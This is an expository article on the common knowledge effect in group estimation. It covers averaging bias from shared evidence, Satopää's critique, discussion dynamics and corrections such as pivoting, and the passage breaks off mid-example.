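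The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the common knowledge effect. The researchers guessed which facts teammates wouldn't share but didn't control who knew what, and the teams never had to agree on a number. The prizes also wouldn't have encouraged students to share what they knew. In each condition, $100 went to the most accurate person, so a student who gave teammates a useful insight was helping two competitors. This probably didn't matter much, since about a hundred people were competing for each prize.

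There is also evidence that groups can benefit from discussing numerical estimates. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, a 2014 paper on group judgment, offers a model of how discussion improves estimates of uncertain quantities. Researchers have had more trouble predicting when groups will benefit. A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that unshared facts produced it, since members may have moved towards whoever seemed most sure of the answer.

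### How much evidence there is on numbers

Experiments in which researchers controlled who held which facts and then had groups agree on a number are much rarer than experiments on group choices. The main ones are Gigone and Hastie's study of grades and Lavery and colleagues' study of dropouts, and only the second had groups estimate anything like a probability. For choices, the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues alone covers 65 studies of hidden profiles, and Myers lists experiments that varied the size of the group, the time it had and whether the task had a clear correct answer.

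Gigone and Hastie measured how much influence an item had, while Lavery and colleagues measured whether discussing unshared items was associated with better judgments, so neither study replicates the other. The 2004 investment experiment by Larson and colleagues also had groups agree on numbers, in this case amounts of money, but it tested whether a faction has more influence when its members base their preferences on the same information. The 2003 paper *The impact of information distribution, ownership, and discussion on group member judgment* proposes a "differential cue weighting model" that is close to Gigone and Hastie's approach but deals with the judgments of individual members.

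Experiments on group estimates are easily confused with hidden-profile studies. Myers (2018) writes that information has more influence on group decisions when it is commonly known than when few people know it, and cites only Gigone and Hastie's experiment on grades for this claim. The many hidden-profile studies add little support for it.

Compromise alone would give shared items more influence than unshared ones, so the shortage of replications matters less for that result than for the finding that discussion adds nothing further. The finding about discussion depends on how people behave when they talk, and it could easily be different in a group that had an hour for one question instead of a few minutes for each of dozens.

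## How averaging produces the effect without discussion

As Gigone and Hastie's results suggest, averaging alone can produce the common knowledge effect, because a cue changes only the estimates of the members who hold it. If a cue moves each holder's estimate by b, and k of the N members hold it, then:

change in the average = (k/N) × b

Suppose three teachers estimate a student's grade on a scale from 0 to 4, and a good entrance test score adds 0.6 to the estimate of any teacher who has seen it. The score raises the average by 0.6 if all three have seen it, by 0.4 if two have and by 0.2 if only one has. In a group of ten, the score would raise the average by only 0.06 if only one teacher had seen it.

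Real groups don't always weight their members' estimates equally. If one teacher's estimate counts for 80% of the group's and the other two teachers' count for 10% each, a score that only she has seen raises the group's estimate by 0.48, while a score that only one of the others has seen raises it by 0.06. If the teacher who sees the score is chosen at random, the score still raises the group's estimate by 0.2 on average, because the weights add up to 100%. If the group reports its median instead, the score may have no effect. For example, if two teachers estimate 3.0 and the one who has seen the score estimates 3.6, the median is 3.0.

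This arithmetic shows that averaging gives shared evidence more weight than equally informative unshared evidence. Forecasting researchers have disagreed about whether the shared evidence gets too much weight or the unshared evidence too little, and the arithmetic doesn't settle that question.

### Ten judges and a coin

*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) models questions on which every piece of evidence measures the same quantity. *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022) restates that model and illustrates the problem with biased coins.

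For example, suppose ten judges want to estimate how often a coin lands heads. The coin is fair, but the judges start with no opinion about it. They all watch the same 10 flips and see 7 heads. Each judge then watches 10 more flips that nobody else sees.

Each judge has seen 20 flips, half of them shared, so her best estimate is halfway between the 70% rate of heads in the shared flips and the rate in her own. The judges' own flips will come up heads 50% of the time on average, so the expected average of their estimates is 60%. Someone who saw all 110 flips would see 57 heads on average and estimate about 52%.

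The average is wrong because it counts the shared flips repeatedly. Averaging the ten estimates gives the same answer as adding up the ten judges' tallies, which contain 200 flips and an expected 120 heads. But 100 of those 200 flips are the same ten flips counted ten times, so the seven heads among them are counted as seventy.

The general version needs a few symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the coin example |
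|---|---|---|
| θ | the true value | 50% |
| s | the shared signal | 70% |
| m | the number of observations behind s | 10 |
| t_i | the unshared signal of judge i | 50% on average |
| ℓ | the number of observations behind each t_i | 10 |
| ω = ℓ/(m+ℓ) | the weight a judge should give her own signal | 0.5 |
| K | the number of judges with an unshared signal | 10 |
| p = K/N | the share of judges with an unshared signal | 1 |

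A judge with an unshared signal estimates (1−ω)s + ωt_i. A judge without one can only estimate s. If t̄ is the average of the unshared signals, the average estimate of the whole group is:

average = (1−p)·s + p·[(1−ω)·s + ω·t̄] = (1−pω)·s + pω·t̄

The unshared signals are right on average, so t̄ has an expected value of θ. Replacing t̄ with θ and subtracting θ gives the expected error, which Palley and Soll call the shared-information bias:

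bias = (1−pω)(s−θ)

In the coin example this is (1 − 0.5) × 20, or 10 percentage points. The full-information estimate is:

full information = (m·s + ℓ·Σt_i)/(m + Kℓ)

It weights each signal by the number of observations behind it and counts the shared signal once.

If only five of the ten judges had flips of their own, p would be 0.5 and the bias would be 15 points, so the expected average would be 65%. Dropping the five judges who saw only the shared flips would bring the average back down to 60%, still above the roughly 53% that all the evidence would then support. Peker points out that excluding the less informed members can't remove the bias, because the better informed members use the shared evidence too.

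"Bias" here means the error that all the judges of a given coin inherit from s, not a general tendency to guess too high or too low. Ten flips of a fair coin are as likely to show three heads as seven, and over many coins the errors in s cancel out. Errors in s are common with this little evidence, since a fair coin splits 7–3 or more unevenly in about a third of all runs of ten flips.

### Why more judges don't fix it

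Averaging reduces errors that differ between people. One judge's own flips may come up heads too often and another's too rarely, but with enough judges these errors cancel. The error from the shared flips is the same in every estimate, so averaging doesn't remove it. The bias formula includes the share of judges with unshared evidence but not the number of judges.

The table shows the effect of adding judges to the group when 10 shared flips of a fair coin gave 7 heads and each judge also has 10 unshared flips. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

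| Judges | Expected average | Typical error of the average | Expected full-information estimate | Typical error with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12.7 | 60% | 12.7 |
| 10 | 60% | 10.3 | 51.8% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 60% | 10.0 | 50.2% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 10.0 | 50.0% | 0.5 |

Nearly all the benefit of averaging comes from the first few judges. Adding more mainly makes the group more consistently wrong. Someone who looked only at how closely the averages of several large groups agreed could easily conclude that 60% was a very reliable figure. Averaging also wastes more information as the group grows, because each new judge brings ten new flips that could have corrected the estimate.

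Averages of real people's estimates can miss by a similar amount. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, reports errors for Palley and Soll's coin experiments, which had between 46 and 125 judges. The average forecast had a typical error of 7.5 points when every judge had their own flips and 12.8 points when only some did. The formula predicts a difference in this direction because a smaller p means a larger bias, but other differences between the sets of coins may have contributed.

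The participants' own habits probably contributed too. In the online companion to their paper, Palley and Soll compare what participants in the first experiment reported with what they should have reported given the flips they saw. The average forecasts were closer to 50% than they should have been, and Palley and Soll suspect that some participants came to the experiment believing that coins are fair.

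In the model, a starting belief that all the judges hold is part of s, as if they had all seen some extra flips. Suppose ten judges each give their belief that coins are usually fair the weight of ten flips with five heads, and then watch a coin whose true rate is 90%. The ten shared flips show nine heads, and each judge's ten private flips also show nine on average. Each judge then has the equivalent of 30 flips with an average of 23 heads, so the expected average of their estimates is 77%. If they combined all the evidence, the belief would count only once against 110 real flips, and the estimate would be 87%. The belief therefore lowers the average by more than it should, even though no judge would list it as evidence.

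### Satopää's objection

In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, the statistician Ville Satopää (2017) responds to an earlier version of Palley and Soll's argument and calls its explanation, double counting, not entirely accurate. In his account, a simple average gives shared evidence the right weight but gives other evidence too little.

He starts with two doctors assessing the same patient, one of whom has seen only an MRI scan and the other only a blood test. Neither result shows any sign of illness, and each doctor puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Both are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 90% likely happen 90% of the time. Someone who had seen both results would be more than 90% sure that the patient is healthy, but the average and median of the doctors' estimates are still 90%. This happens even though the doctors share hardly any evidence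 that could be counted twice.

The example works because each result made the doctor who saw it more confident. If 95% of such patients were healthy and each result had lowered a doctor's estimate to 90%, someone with both results would probably be less than 90% sure the patient was healthy. To know whether the average is too high or too low, we need to know what the doctors estimated before they saw their results.

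In Satopää's more formal example, two experts start from an estimate of 0. They share one piece of evidence, and each has one of their own. The three pieces are independent and add up, so the full-information estimate is their sum. Satopää uses symbols, but if, for example, the shared piece is worth 4 and each unshared piece is worth −1, both experts report 4 − 1 = 3. The average is also 3, while the full-information estimate is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2.

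The average contains all of the shared 4 but only half of each −1, because one person out of two holds each −1 (k/N = 1/2). Another of Satopää's examples has three forecasters and five pieces of evidence. All three know one piece, two know another, and each of the other three pieces is known to only one forecaster. The average gives the five pieces weights of 1, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If every piece deserves a weight of 1, the average underweights all but the one that everybody knows.

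For someone who sees two reports of 3, the best rule that uses only the reports gives an answer above 3, although lowering it towards 2 might seem right. That person can't tell from the reports how the 3s came about, and the table shows three of the possibilities.

| Shared piece | Unshared pieces | Reports | Average | Full-information estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 and −1 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 2 |
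| 2 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 5 |

If all three pieces vary equally from case to case, the middle row is the typical case when both experts report 3. Both reports are well above 0, usually because the shared and unshared pieces are all somewhat positive. The best linear rule multiplies each report by 2/3 and adds the results, which gives 4. In the top row, this is less accurate than the average of the reports, but over many cases it cuts the mean squared distance from the full-information estimate by a third, from 0.50 to 0.33 if each piece has a variance of 1.

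The rule gives the shared piece a weight of 4/3, which is too high, and each unshared piece a weight of 2/3, which is still too low. A rule that uses only the reports can't raise the weight of the unshared pieces without also raising that of the shared one. Satopää therefore concludes that deliberately overweighting shared evidence can be worthwhile.

Satopää also proved more generally that, for calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree, any weighted average with weights fixed in advance fails to use all the information in their forecasts. It is right on average, but it stays too close to the estimate that someone with no evidence would give. A second theorem extends the result about unused information to almost any rule that lands strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when forecasters disagree, including trimmed means and, in most realistic cases, the median. It assumes each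 forecaster has finite information, which Satopää argues is always true in practice.

These proofs depend on calibration. When forecasters disagree because they make mistakes, an average that stays in the middle of their forecasts cancels some of those mistakes, and Satopää accepts that averages are useful for this. But the same average loses some of the forecasters' knowledge when they disagree because they know different things.

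### Why the two diagnoses differ

Palley and Soll's coin example and Satopää's expert example require different ways of combining evidence. In the coin example, every judge sees flips of the same coin, so someone who has seen more flips should give each one less weight, and adding up the judges' estimates would make no sense. In Satopää's example, the pieces of evidence concern different things, so a piece worth 4 is still worth 4 when another is added, and averaging the pieces discards part of the evidence.

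This also reconciles two claims that seem to conflict. In *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, Palley (2016) states that a simple average works best when forecasts come from independent and identical sources. Satopää shows that the best way to combine two independent forecasts is to add their differences from the starting estimate. In Palley's case, the sources are separate measurements of one quantity, such as each judge's own flips of the same coin. Their errors are independent, but if one judge sees many heads, the others probably will too. In Satopää's case, one expert's information doesn't help predict the other's.

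Satopää's diagnosis is that averaging gives shared information its correct weight but gives too little to information that only one person has. Suppose three teachers are estimating a student's grade, and good attendance and a good test score each add 0.6 to the expected grade. All three know the attendance record, but only one knows the test score. If attendance and test scores are unrelated, all three teachers add 0.6 for good attendance, and one adds another 0.6 for the test. The average of their estimates therefore includes the full 0.6 for attendance but only 0.2 for the test.

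But suppose students with good attendance are also 50 percentage points more likely to have a good test score. A teacher who hasn't seen the score will then partly guess it from attendance. She will therefore be right to give good attendance a weight of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. With two such teachers and one who has the score, the average weight is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8 for attendance and 0.2 for the test. Unshared evidence still gets too little weight, but shared evidence now gets too much, because two of the teachers used attendance to guess a score that their colleague already had.

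The coin is an extreme case of this. Each judge uses the ten shared flips in place of ninety others that she hasn't seen. One more head among the shared flips raises every judge's estimate, and so the average, by 5 points, while one more head among a single judge's own flips raises the average by half a point. If a judge had seen all 110 flips, an extra head of either kind should raise her estimate by 0.9 points.

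| | Shared item, weight in the average | Shared item, correct weight | Unshared item, weight in the average | Unshared item, correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance and test unrelated | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attendance and test related | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| One head among the coin flips | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In all three rows, the unshared item gets too little weight. The dispute is over whether the shared item gets too much, which depends on how far that item overlaps with what other members know. In experiments on cue weights, researchers partly control this overlap. If they invent students whose attendance and test scores are unrelated, and the teachers also treat these cues as unrelated, averaging underweights the unshared cues but doesn't overweight the shared ones. When teachers assess real students, averaging is more likely to both underweight the unshared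 cues and overweight the shared ones.

Palley and Satopää later wrote together, in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (2023), that when judges share information, a simple average gives it too much weight relative to what they know privately. Their earlier accounts already agreed about these relative weights.

Another difference is that Palley and Soll's formula describes the error for a particular value of s, such as seven heads in ten flips, while Satopää's theorems describe how well a rule does over all possible cases, for someone who never sees s. Both can be true of the same coin. Suppose every possible rate of heads was equally likely beforehand, which affects the judges' estimates as if they had seen one extra head and one extra tail. The expected average of the ten judges is then 59.1%. Over many coins, the best linear correction for someone who sees only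 their estimates is to move the average about 4% further from 50%, here to 59.5%. The full-information estimate is 51.8%, so the correction makes the average slightly worse, as it did in the top row of Satopää's example, because someone who sees only the ten estimates cannot tell that the shared flips were unusual.

The data from real forecasters don't settle which diagnosis is more useful in general. Satopää cites the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of probability forecasts on world events. Moving the average forecasts away from 50%, known as extremizing, significantly reduced their squared error, as he would expect if forecasters had read different things. In their coin experiments, Palley and Soll tried moving the average away from what the judges shared. This helped most when the coin's true rate was near 50%, where extremizing helps least. But they attribute that pattern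 to the participants' tendency to lean towards 50%, and everyone's evidence in a coin experiment is guaranteed to measure the same thing, which isn't true of questions about world events.

### When averaging does little harm

Averaging works in Satopää's example of an ox at a country fair in 1906. Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of its weight, and their average came within a pound of the true weight of 1,198 pounds. Everyone had looked at the same ox, so there was little unshared evidence to lose, and averaging could cancel individual mistakes.

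This is consistent with the bias formula, which measures distance from the truth, not from the best estimate that the evidence allows. If nobody has any unshared evidence, pω is zero and the bias is the whole of s − θ, the largest it can be for a given s. But with only the shared flips to go on, ten judges would all report 70% for a fair coin, and so would anyone who pooled their evidence. Averaging therefore adds no error, although the estimate is 20 points off.

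Averaging also does little harm when the shared evidence is much better than the rest. If the judges had watched 1,000 shared flips of a fair coin and 10 of their own each, the shared rate would typically be within about 1.6 percentage points of 50%. Averaging would give the shared flips 99% of the weight instead of the ideal 91%, but this would typically move the estimate by only about 0.4 points.

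The shared evidence has to be compared with all the unshared evidence in the group, which is easy to miss from one member's point of view. Suppose 1,000 judges watch the same 100 flips of a fair coin, 60 of which come up heads, and each also sees a single flip of her own. To each judge the evidence looks almost entirely shared, and she is right to give her own flip about 1% of the weight. But the group has 1,000 unshared flips and only 100 shared ones. The judges' average estimate of the chance of heads is expected to be 59.9%, while the full-information estimate, based on all 1,100 flips, is expected to be 50.9%.

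When people agree, averaging their estimates is safe with some kinds of evidence but not others. If the coin's shared flips and each person's own flips all show 50% heads, the average and the full-information estimate are both 50%. The two doctors also agree, but their agreement should raise the estimate above their average of 90%.

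## What discussion adds to the effect

Averaging gives less weight to facts that only some members know, and discussion is the obvious remedy. If a good test score should raise an estimate by six points but only one of three teachers has seen it, the average of their estimates rises by two. The group can recover the other four points if that teacher mentions the score, her colleagues believe it, and each of them also adds six points.

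Often only part of this happens. If she has a 30% chance of mentioning the score, and her colleagues add three points each when they hear it, the average rises by four points when she mentions it and by two when she doesn't, or 2.6 overall. That is only 0.6 points more than they would get by averaging their estimates without meeting. When a fact goes unmentioned, the group keeps the error it would have made by averaging. Discussion makes the common knowledge effect worse only if it gives shared facts extra weight or reduces the weight the unshared fact already had through its holder's estimate. There is a lot of evidence that groups fail to correct the error in the average, but much less that they add to it.

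### Whether anyone mentions the fact

In 1987 Stasser and Titus proposed a simple reason why groups talk mostly about shared facts, which is that more people can bring them up. If each of the n members who know a fact has the same chance p of mentioning it, independently of the others, the chance that the group hears it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that everyone who knows the fact stays silent. If p is 0.3, the group has a 30% chance of hearing a fact that one member knows, a 66% chance if three members know it and an 88% chance if six do. This difference arises even though members in the model are as willing to mention unshared facts as shared ones.

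The formula fits quite well with a 1989 experiment that Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons (2005) describe in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*. Groups of six discussed three options for 15 minutes before trying to choose one. They mentioned 21% of the facts that only one member knew and 70% of those that everyone knew. With p at 0.21, the formula predicts 76% for the shared facts, so the number of people who could mention each fact is enough to explain the whole gap.

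Longer discussions should help, because a group eventually runs out of shared facts to mention. Suppose three members all know the same twelve facts, and each also knows four that the others don't. Suppose also that every ten minutes, each member has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact she knows that nobody has brought up yet.

| Part of the discussion | New shared facts | New unshared facts |
|---|---|---|
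| First ten minutes | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Second ten minutes | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Third ten minutes | 0.9 | 1.8 |

After ten minutes, the group would have heard only 30% of the unshared facts. After half an hour, it has heard 66% of them, along with 96% of the shared ones. *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2007) cites a 1996 study of medical teams by Larson and colleagues as evidence that the balance shifts toward unshared facts as discussion continues. That study also found that teams were more likely to repeat shared facts than unshared ones, and that high-status members were more likely than others to repeat the unshared ones.

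In experiments like these, the researcher decides who knows what, but Abele and colleagues studied 25 groups of business executives who had chosen for themselves what to read. As part of a leadership course, the executives had to rank four candidates for president of a division of a fictional company. Each spent an hour alone with a database of roughly 400 items about the candidates, and the next day they met in groups of four to six. The members of a typical group had opened 316 items between them, including 85 that everyone had opened and 44 that only one member had. They mentioned about 27 items in the discussion. An item had a 12.7% chance of coming up if everyone had read it, 8.3% if some had and 3.7% if only one had.

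This pattern fits the sampling formula, but the most likely explanation is that executives agree about what matters in a hiring decision, so they read the same things and then talk about them. Abele and colleagues checked how many of 576 other executives on the course had opened each item. On average, 85% had opened the items that everyone in a group had read, compared with only 30% for those that a single member had read. Once the researchers took this popularity into account, the number of group members who had read an item no longer predicted whether anyone mentioned it.

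A group that discusses mostly shared facts may be discussing the facts worth discussing. The common knowledge effect concerns equally informative facts, and outside the laboratory it's hard to know which facts those are. But an item's popularity shows only what executives believe is important, and they could all be overlooking the same thing.

### Whether the others believe it

Colleagues can confirm a shared fact from their own reading, but for an unshared fact they have to rely on one person's memory. Of the items mentioned in the executives' discussions, groups repeated 36% of those that everyone had read and 26% of the others. The difference is only just significant, but here the number of people who had read an item did matter, and its popularity among other executives didn't. Repeated items were also more likely to appear in the groups' final lists of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses,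 which included 29% of them and 14% of the items mentioned only once.

Some caution about unshared facts is reasonable, since a colleague may have misread or misremembered something. Abele and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Parks and Cowlin in which groups brought up more unshared facts when they could check what people said against the original material during the discussion. Providing the material is an easy way to address both factual mistakes and the social reluctance to rely on unshared facts.

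People seem to reward each other for repeating what everybody knows. Sunstein describes studies in which people rated both themselves and the person they were talking to as more knowledgeable and competent after hearing facts they already knew. He also reports that low-status members become increasingly reluctant to repeat unshared facts as a discussion goes on. A junior member may have to tell her colleagues things they already know before they will take her seriously about anything else.

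Members also judge new facts by how well they fit the opinion they arrived with. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiments with written discussion records, people rated facts that supported their first choice more favourably than facts against it, which helped explain why so many stuck with the wrong candidate.

Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, tested whether support from colleagues makes this worse. In sessions of four, 120 students chose between two applicants for a travel agency job. Each student read one sheet of facts, made a choice and then received three more sheets, which supposedly belonged to the other members. Three quarters of the new facts went against the student's choice, and the four sheets together favoured the other applicant.

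Before handing out these sheets, the researchers told some students that two of their three colleagues agreed with them, told others that all three disagreed, and told the rest nothing. Students who believed they were in the majority rated the new facts with more bias than those who believed they were in the minority, and were less likely to switch to the better applicant. The biased ratings explained part of the difference in switching. Telling students that the task had a demonstrably correct answer reduced the bias, but only if they hadn't heard what their colleagues preferred.

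These students made choices, but the same bias would distort an estimate. Suppose a good test score should raise a grade by three points and a poor one should lower it by three, which gives the score a weight of six. Two teachers read the attendance record and then hear about the score from a colleague. They make the full adjustment if the score fits the attendance record, but adjust by only one point if it doesn't. If attendance and scores are unrelated, a regression on their estimates will give the score a weight of four, and attendance two points more than it should have. Hearing about the score therefore increases the weight of both, although the teachers have learned nothing new about attendance.

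In that example, half the scores fit the teachers' first opinions, but in a hidden profile most of the unshared evidence contradicts members' first opinions by design. Experiments with hidden profiles therefore probably exaggerate how much this bias harms a group's judgments in ordinary cases.

### Who gets the most influence

A group can also favour shared facts because of whom it listens to. In 1997 Kameda, Ohtsubo and Takezawa suggested that members who hold mostly shared information, whom they called cognitively central, have more influence because they and the other members can confirm each other's statements. A member's centrality score is the number of facts she shares with each other member, added up across those members.

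| Teacher | Facts she has read | Centrality | Share of influence, if proportional to centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | attendance, homework, essay | 3 | 37.5% |
| Beth | attendance, homework, test | 3 | 37.5% |
| Carol | attendance, interview, reference | 2 | 25% |

Each of these invented teachers has read three facts, but the attendance record is the only one of Carol's that her colleagues have also read. If all three teachers had equal influence, the homework record would get two thirds of its proper weight, and each fact that only one teacher had read would get one third. If influence is proportional to centrality, the homework record gets three quarters of its proper weight and Carol's interview gets one quarter. The essay and the test gain a little because the teachers who read them are central, but the four unshared facts still lose weight on average. Random differences in influence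 would cancel out over many cases, but these differences don't, because a peripheral member is by definition someone who knows things that others don't.

Abele and colleagues found that the more central an executive was in her group, the closer the group's final ranking of the candidates came to the ranking she had made alone. This held after they controlled for how much she had read and how close her ranking was to that of outside experts. How much she talked did not explain the result, since the average correlation between talking and influence was −0.01.

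But their measure of influence has a weakness. People who have read the same things tend to form similar opinions, so a central member will often start near the middle of the group. If the group simply averaged its members' rankings, the result would then be closer to her ranking than to a peripheral member's, even if nobody deferred to anyone. To show that central members pull the group towards them, the researchers would have had to control for how close each member was to the group's average before the discussion. Averaging alone could also explain why groups came closer to the experts' ranking than their members did on average.

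### Whether the estimate moves

Group members can hear a fact from a colleague, accept it and still hardly change their estimates. In *The impact of information distribution, ownership, and discussion on group member judgment* (2003), Chernyshenko and colleagues proposed the differential cue weighting model to describe how members weigh such facts. Under this model, the member who contributes an unshared fact can give it as much weight as a shared one, but the other members give it less.

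If the teacher who saw the test score gives it its full six points and each of her two colleagues gives it w, then the weight in their average after the discussion is:

(6 + 2w)/3

If her colleagues ignore the score, w is zero and the score's weight in the average stays at two. If they give it half its proper weight, its weight in the average rises to four, and the common knowledge effect shrinks from four points to two. On this model, discussion can't make the effect worse unless it changes the weight of shared facts. Gigone and Hastie's data suggest that discussion left the effect roughly unchanged. In their groups, w may have been close to zero, or some groups may have used unshared facts while others gave extra weight to shared ones, so that the two cancelled out.

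Gigone and Hastie concluded that members of their groups traded opinions but "paid little attention to anything else". According to Brodbeck and colleagues, the groups made 36 decisions in 56 minutes on average, or about one every 93 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a member to explain why a test score should change everyone's mind.

Groups with more time don't always behave this way. Brodbeck and colleagues describe a study by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington in which about a third of juries voted early and frequently. Another third first reviewed the evidence and tried to fit it into a plausible story, and the rest had no clear style. A group that starts from the evidence has a better chance of learning what only one member knows.

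Brodbeck and colleagues also argue that exchanging facts can't improve a decision if every member's own information already points to the right answer. This is true of choices, but exchanging facts can still improve a numerical estimate, which can be far from the true value even when every member's information points in the right direction.

### What weakens the effect

Most proposed remedies make unshared facts easier to find or give members a reason to look for them. According to Myers, an experiment by Stasser, Vaughan and Stewart (2000) showed that a group can overcome its preference for shared facts if someone announces at the start which member has extra information and what kind it is, without saying what it shows. The other members then know whom to ask, and they may worry less that nobody else can confirm the answer. In an earlier experiment by Stewart and Stasser, groups whose members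 had explicit areas of expertise included more unshared facts in their written summaries.

Disagreement before the discussion may also help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked people which of several applicants they would hire as an airline pilot, then formed some groups whose members all agreed and others with at least one dissenter. Myers reports that the groups with disagreement spent more time on unshared facts and made better decisions. But Stasser and Titus's groups whose members were split between B and C still decided poorly. The benefit may also be smaller for estimates, because people who disagree about a number can compromise without hearing each other's reasons.

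Myers's own experiments on conflicting interests are especially relevant, because in the first one he asked for probabilities as well as choices. Groups decided, for example, which of two candidates would win an election. Everyone had one useful fact, and either everyone or just one member had a second. Each fact pointed to the winner two thirds of the time, and in some groups the experimenter announced who held the second. After the discussion, each student gave the probability that the option favoured by the second fact was correct. Myers did not find the effect. That result is more informative because each of his 117 students took part in three rounds with new partners, which gave him 115 group decisions to compare instead of the 39 from a single round.

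| | Everyone had the second fact | One member had it, and the group knew who | One member had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts favoured the same option | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| The facts favoured different options | 53% | 49% | 49% |

The bottom row is more revealing. When the two facts conflict, the right answer is 50%. A student who knew only the first fact should say 33%, so if the member with the second fact had not shared it, the three students would have averaged about 39%. They averaged 49%, which suggests that the other two heard the fact and used it. In the top row, the right answer is 80%, but even the students who had both facts estimated only 69%. This is so close to the 67% that one fact would justify that the row reveals little.

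Myers also tested whether he could rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, or about seven or eight percentage points, and he could in three of four comparisons. One of the three is doubtful because his averages imply a gap of four points between the first and last columns of the bottom row, but his test uses about one point. With the larger gap, he probably couldn't have ruled out a difference of half a standard deviation. Even so, four points is much less than the eleven or so that would be expected without discussion.

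We can't conclude that conflicting interests made the difference, because every group in the experiment had them. The instructions are at least as good an explanation. Students who lacked the second fact read that it existed and how reliable it was. In the election example, they knew that a newspaper's endorsement had predicted two of the last three winners, but not which candidate the newspaper had endorsed this time. They therefore knew exactly what to ask, whereas members of a real panel usually don't know what information they're missing.

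His second experiment took place at a public meeting in 2011 about cuts to a school district's budget. Eighty residents discussed the cuts in groups of five, and their briefing packets contained arguments for and against cutting sports teams. In each group, every member received one pair of arguments, and only one member received another pair. Afterwards, residents said they had thought about both pairs equally, considered them equally important and agreed with them equally. Myers acknowledges that they may have known the arguments already. Asking people what influenced them is also a poor way to look for this effect, since the members of Gigone and Hastie's groups didn't notice it.

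### Sunstein's case against discussion

Sunstein uses the common knowledge effect as part of a broader argument that discussion is often a bad way to find out what a group knows. He argues that members hold back because the others seem to know better or because they fear disapproval. He gives the example of five lawyers deciding whether to appeal a ruling. All five know the same reasons why an appeal would fail, and each also knows a different reason why it might succeed. The shared reasons are more likely to come up, so the lawyers may decide against an appeal they should have made. He wants groups to restructure their discussions, for example by having members state their views anonymously beforehand, or to make more use of averages and of markets in which people bet on the answer.

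Much of Sunstein's evidence comes from hidden profiles, which groups that get no help usually solve between 0% and 30% of the time, according to Brodbeck and colleagues. But this low success rate doesn't show that discussion caused the errors, because nearly all members of such groups start with the wrong answer. Sunstein also misreads the one condition of Stasser and Titus's experiment in which discussion appeared to work. He says that each member had two thirds of the information, and that support for the best candidate rose from 67% to 85% apparently because members exchanged facts and reasons. Every member had read all the information, so there were no unshared facts to exchange.

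When Sunstein repeated the argument in his 2006 book *Infotopia*, several political theorists replied. In *On Sunstein's Infotopia*, Estlund (2009) objects that the book keeps changing the standard of comparison. He argues that to find out what discussion contributes, one should combine members' answers in the same way before and after it and compare the results. Whether the group matches its best member is a separate question, and usually not a useful one, since nobody knows in advance who the best member is. Estlund also points out that, by Sunstein's own account, groups did better than their average member on brainteasers. This shows that discussion is better than picking a member at random, but not that it is better than a vote.

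Estlund also doubts that estimating weights or the number of beans in a jar is a fair test of discussion. If one person thinks a man weighs 170 pounds and another thinks 180, neither can say much to change the other's mind. That objection is sound for estimates of this kind, but Gigone and Hastie's groups and the groups that judged dropouts did have facts to share, and discussion still brought no clear gain. Estlund adds that findings about small meetings may not apply to public debate across a whole country, but this objection does not cover a committee that meets and reports one number.

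Mackie (2009), in *Astroturfing Infotopia*, replies that the flaws Sunstein describes don't affect ideal deliberation. The common knowledge effect would indeed vanish if every member mentioned every fact and everyone weighed the facts correctly. But sincerity and equal status aren't enough to eliminate it. Three honest teachers who respect each other and compromise on the average of their estimates will produce the full effect.

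Other defenders of discussion put more weight on argument. Mercier and Landemore, in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, hold that individual reasoning works best when people produce and evaluate arguments in public deliberation. In *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, Manin (2017) argues that free speech and a diverse group don't guarantee that opposing views will meet, so somebody has to arrange for them to. If Mercier, Landemore and Manin are right, groups that settle a grade in a minute and a half are a poor test of discussion, because they argue so little.

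Gigone and Hastie found that members' first estimates carried the common knowledge effect. This challenges defenders of discussion, because talking did so little to repair the estimates, and it also challenges Sunstein, who blames the meeting. He accepts that shared facts influence a group partly through what its members think beforehand, but he says discussion then increases the influence of those facts. The regressions found no sign of that in these groups, and replacing the meeting with an average of private estimates wouldn't have removed the effect from the grades. Sunstein's complaint about confidence is stronger. He cites evidence that people become surer of their judgments after discussion even when the judgments haven't improved, which could mislead someone who relies on a group's estimate.

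## Corrections that have been tested

In Satopää's example, both experts report 3 whether their combined evidence adds up to 2, 4 or 5. Asking each expert one more question can distinguish these cases.

### Pivoting

Palley and Soll ask each forecaster for her own estimate and for a peer prediction, her guess of the other forecasters' average estimate. A forecaster knows the shared evidence but has to guess what only her colleagues know, so her peer prediction usually lies closer to the shared evidence than her own estimate does. The difference between the average estimate and the average peer prediction therefore shows the direction in which the shared evidence biases the group. Their correction, called pivoting, moves the average estimate in the opposite direction.

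In the coin example, ten judges all see the same ten flips of a fair coin, seven of them heads, and each also sees ten private flips. A judge whose private flips show five heads estimates 60%. Her best guess is that her colleagues' private flips also came up heads 60% of the time, so she expects their estimates to average 65%, halfway between 60% and the 70% they all saw. The table shows one possible set of answers.

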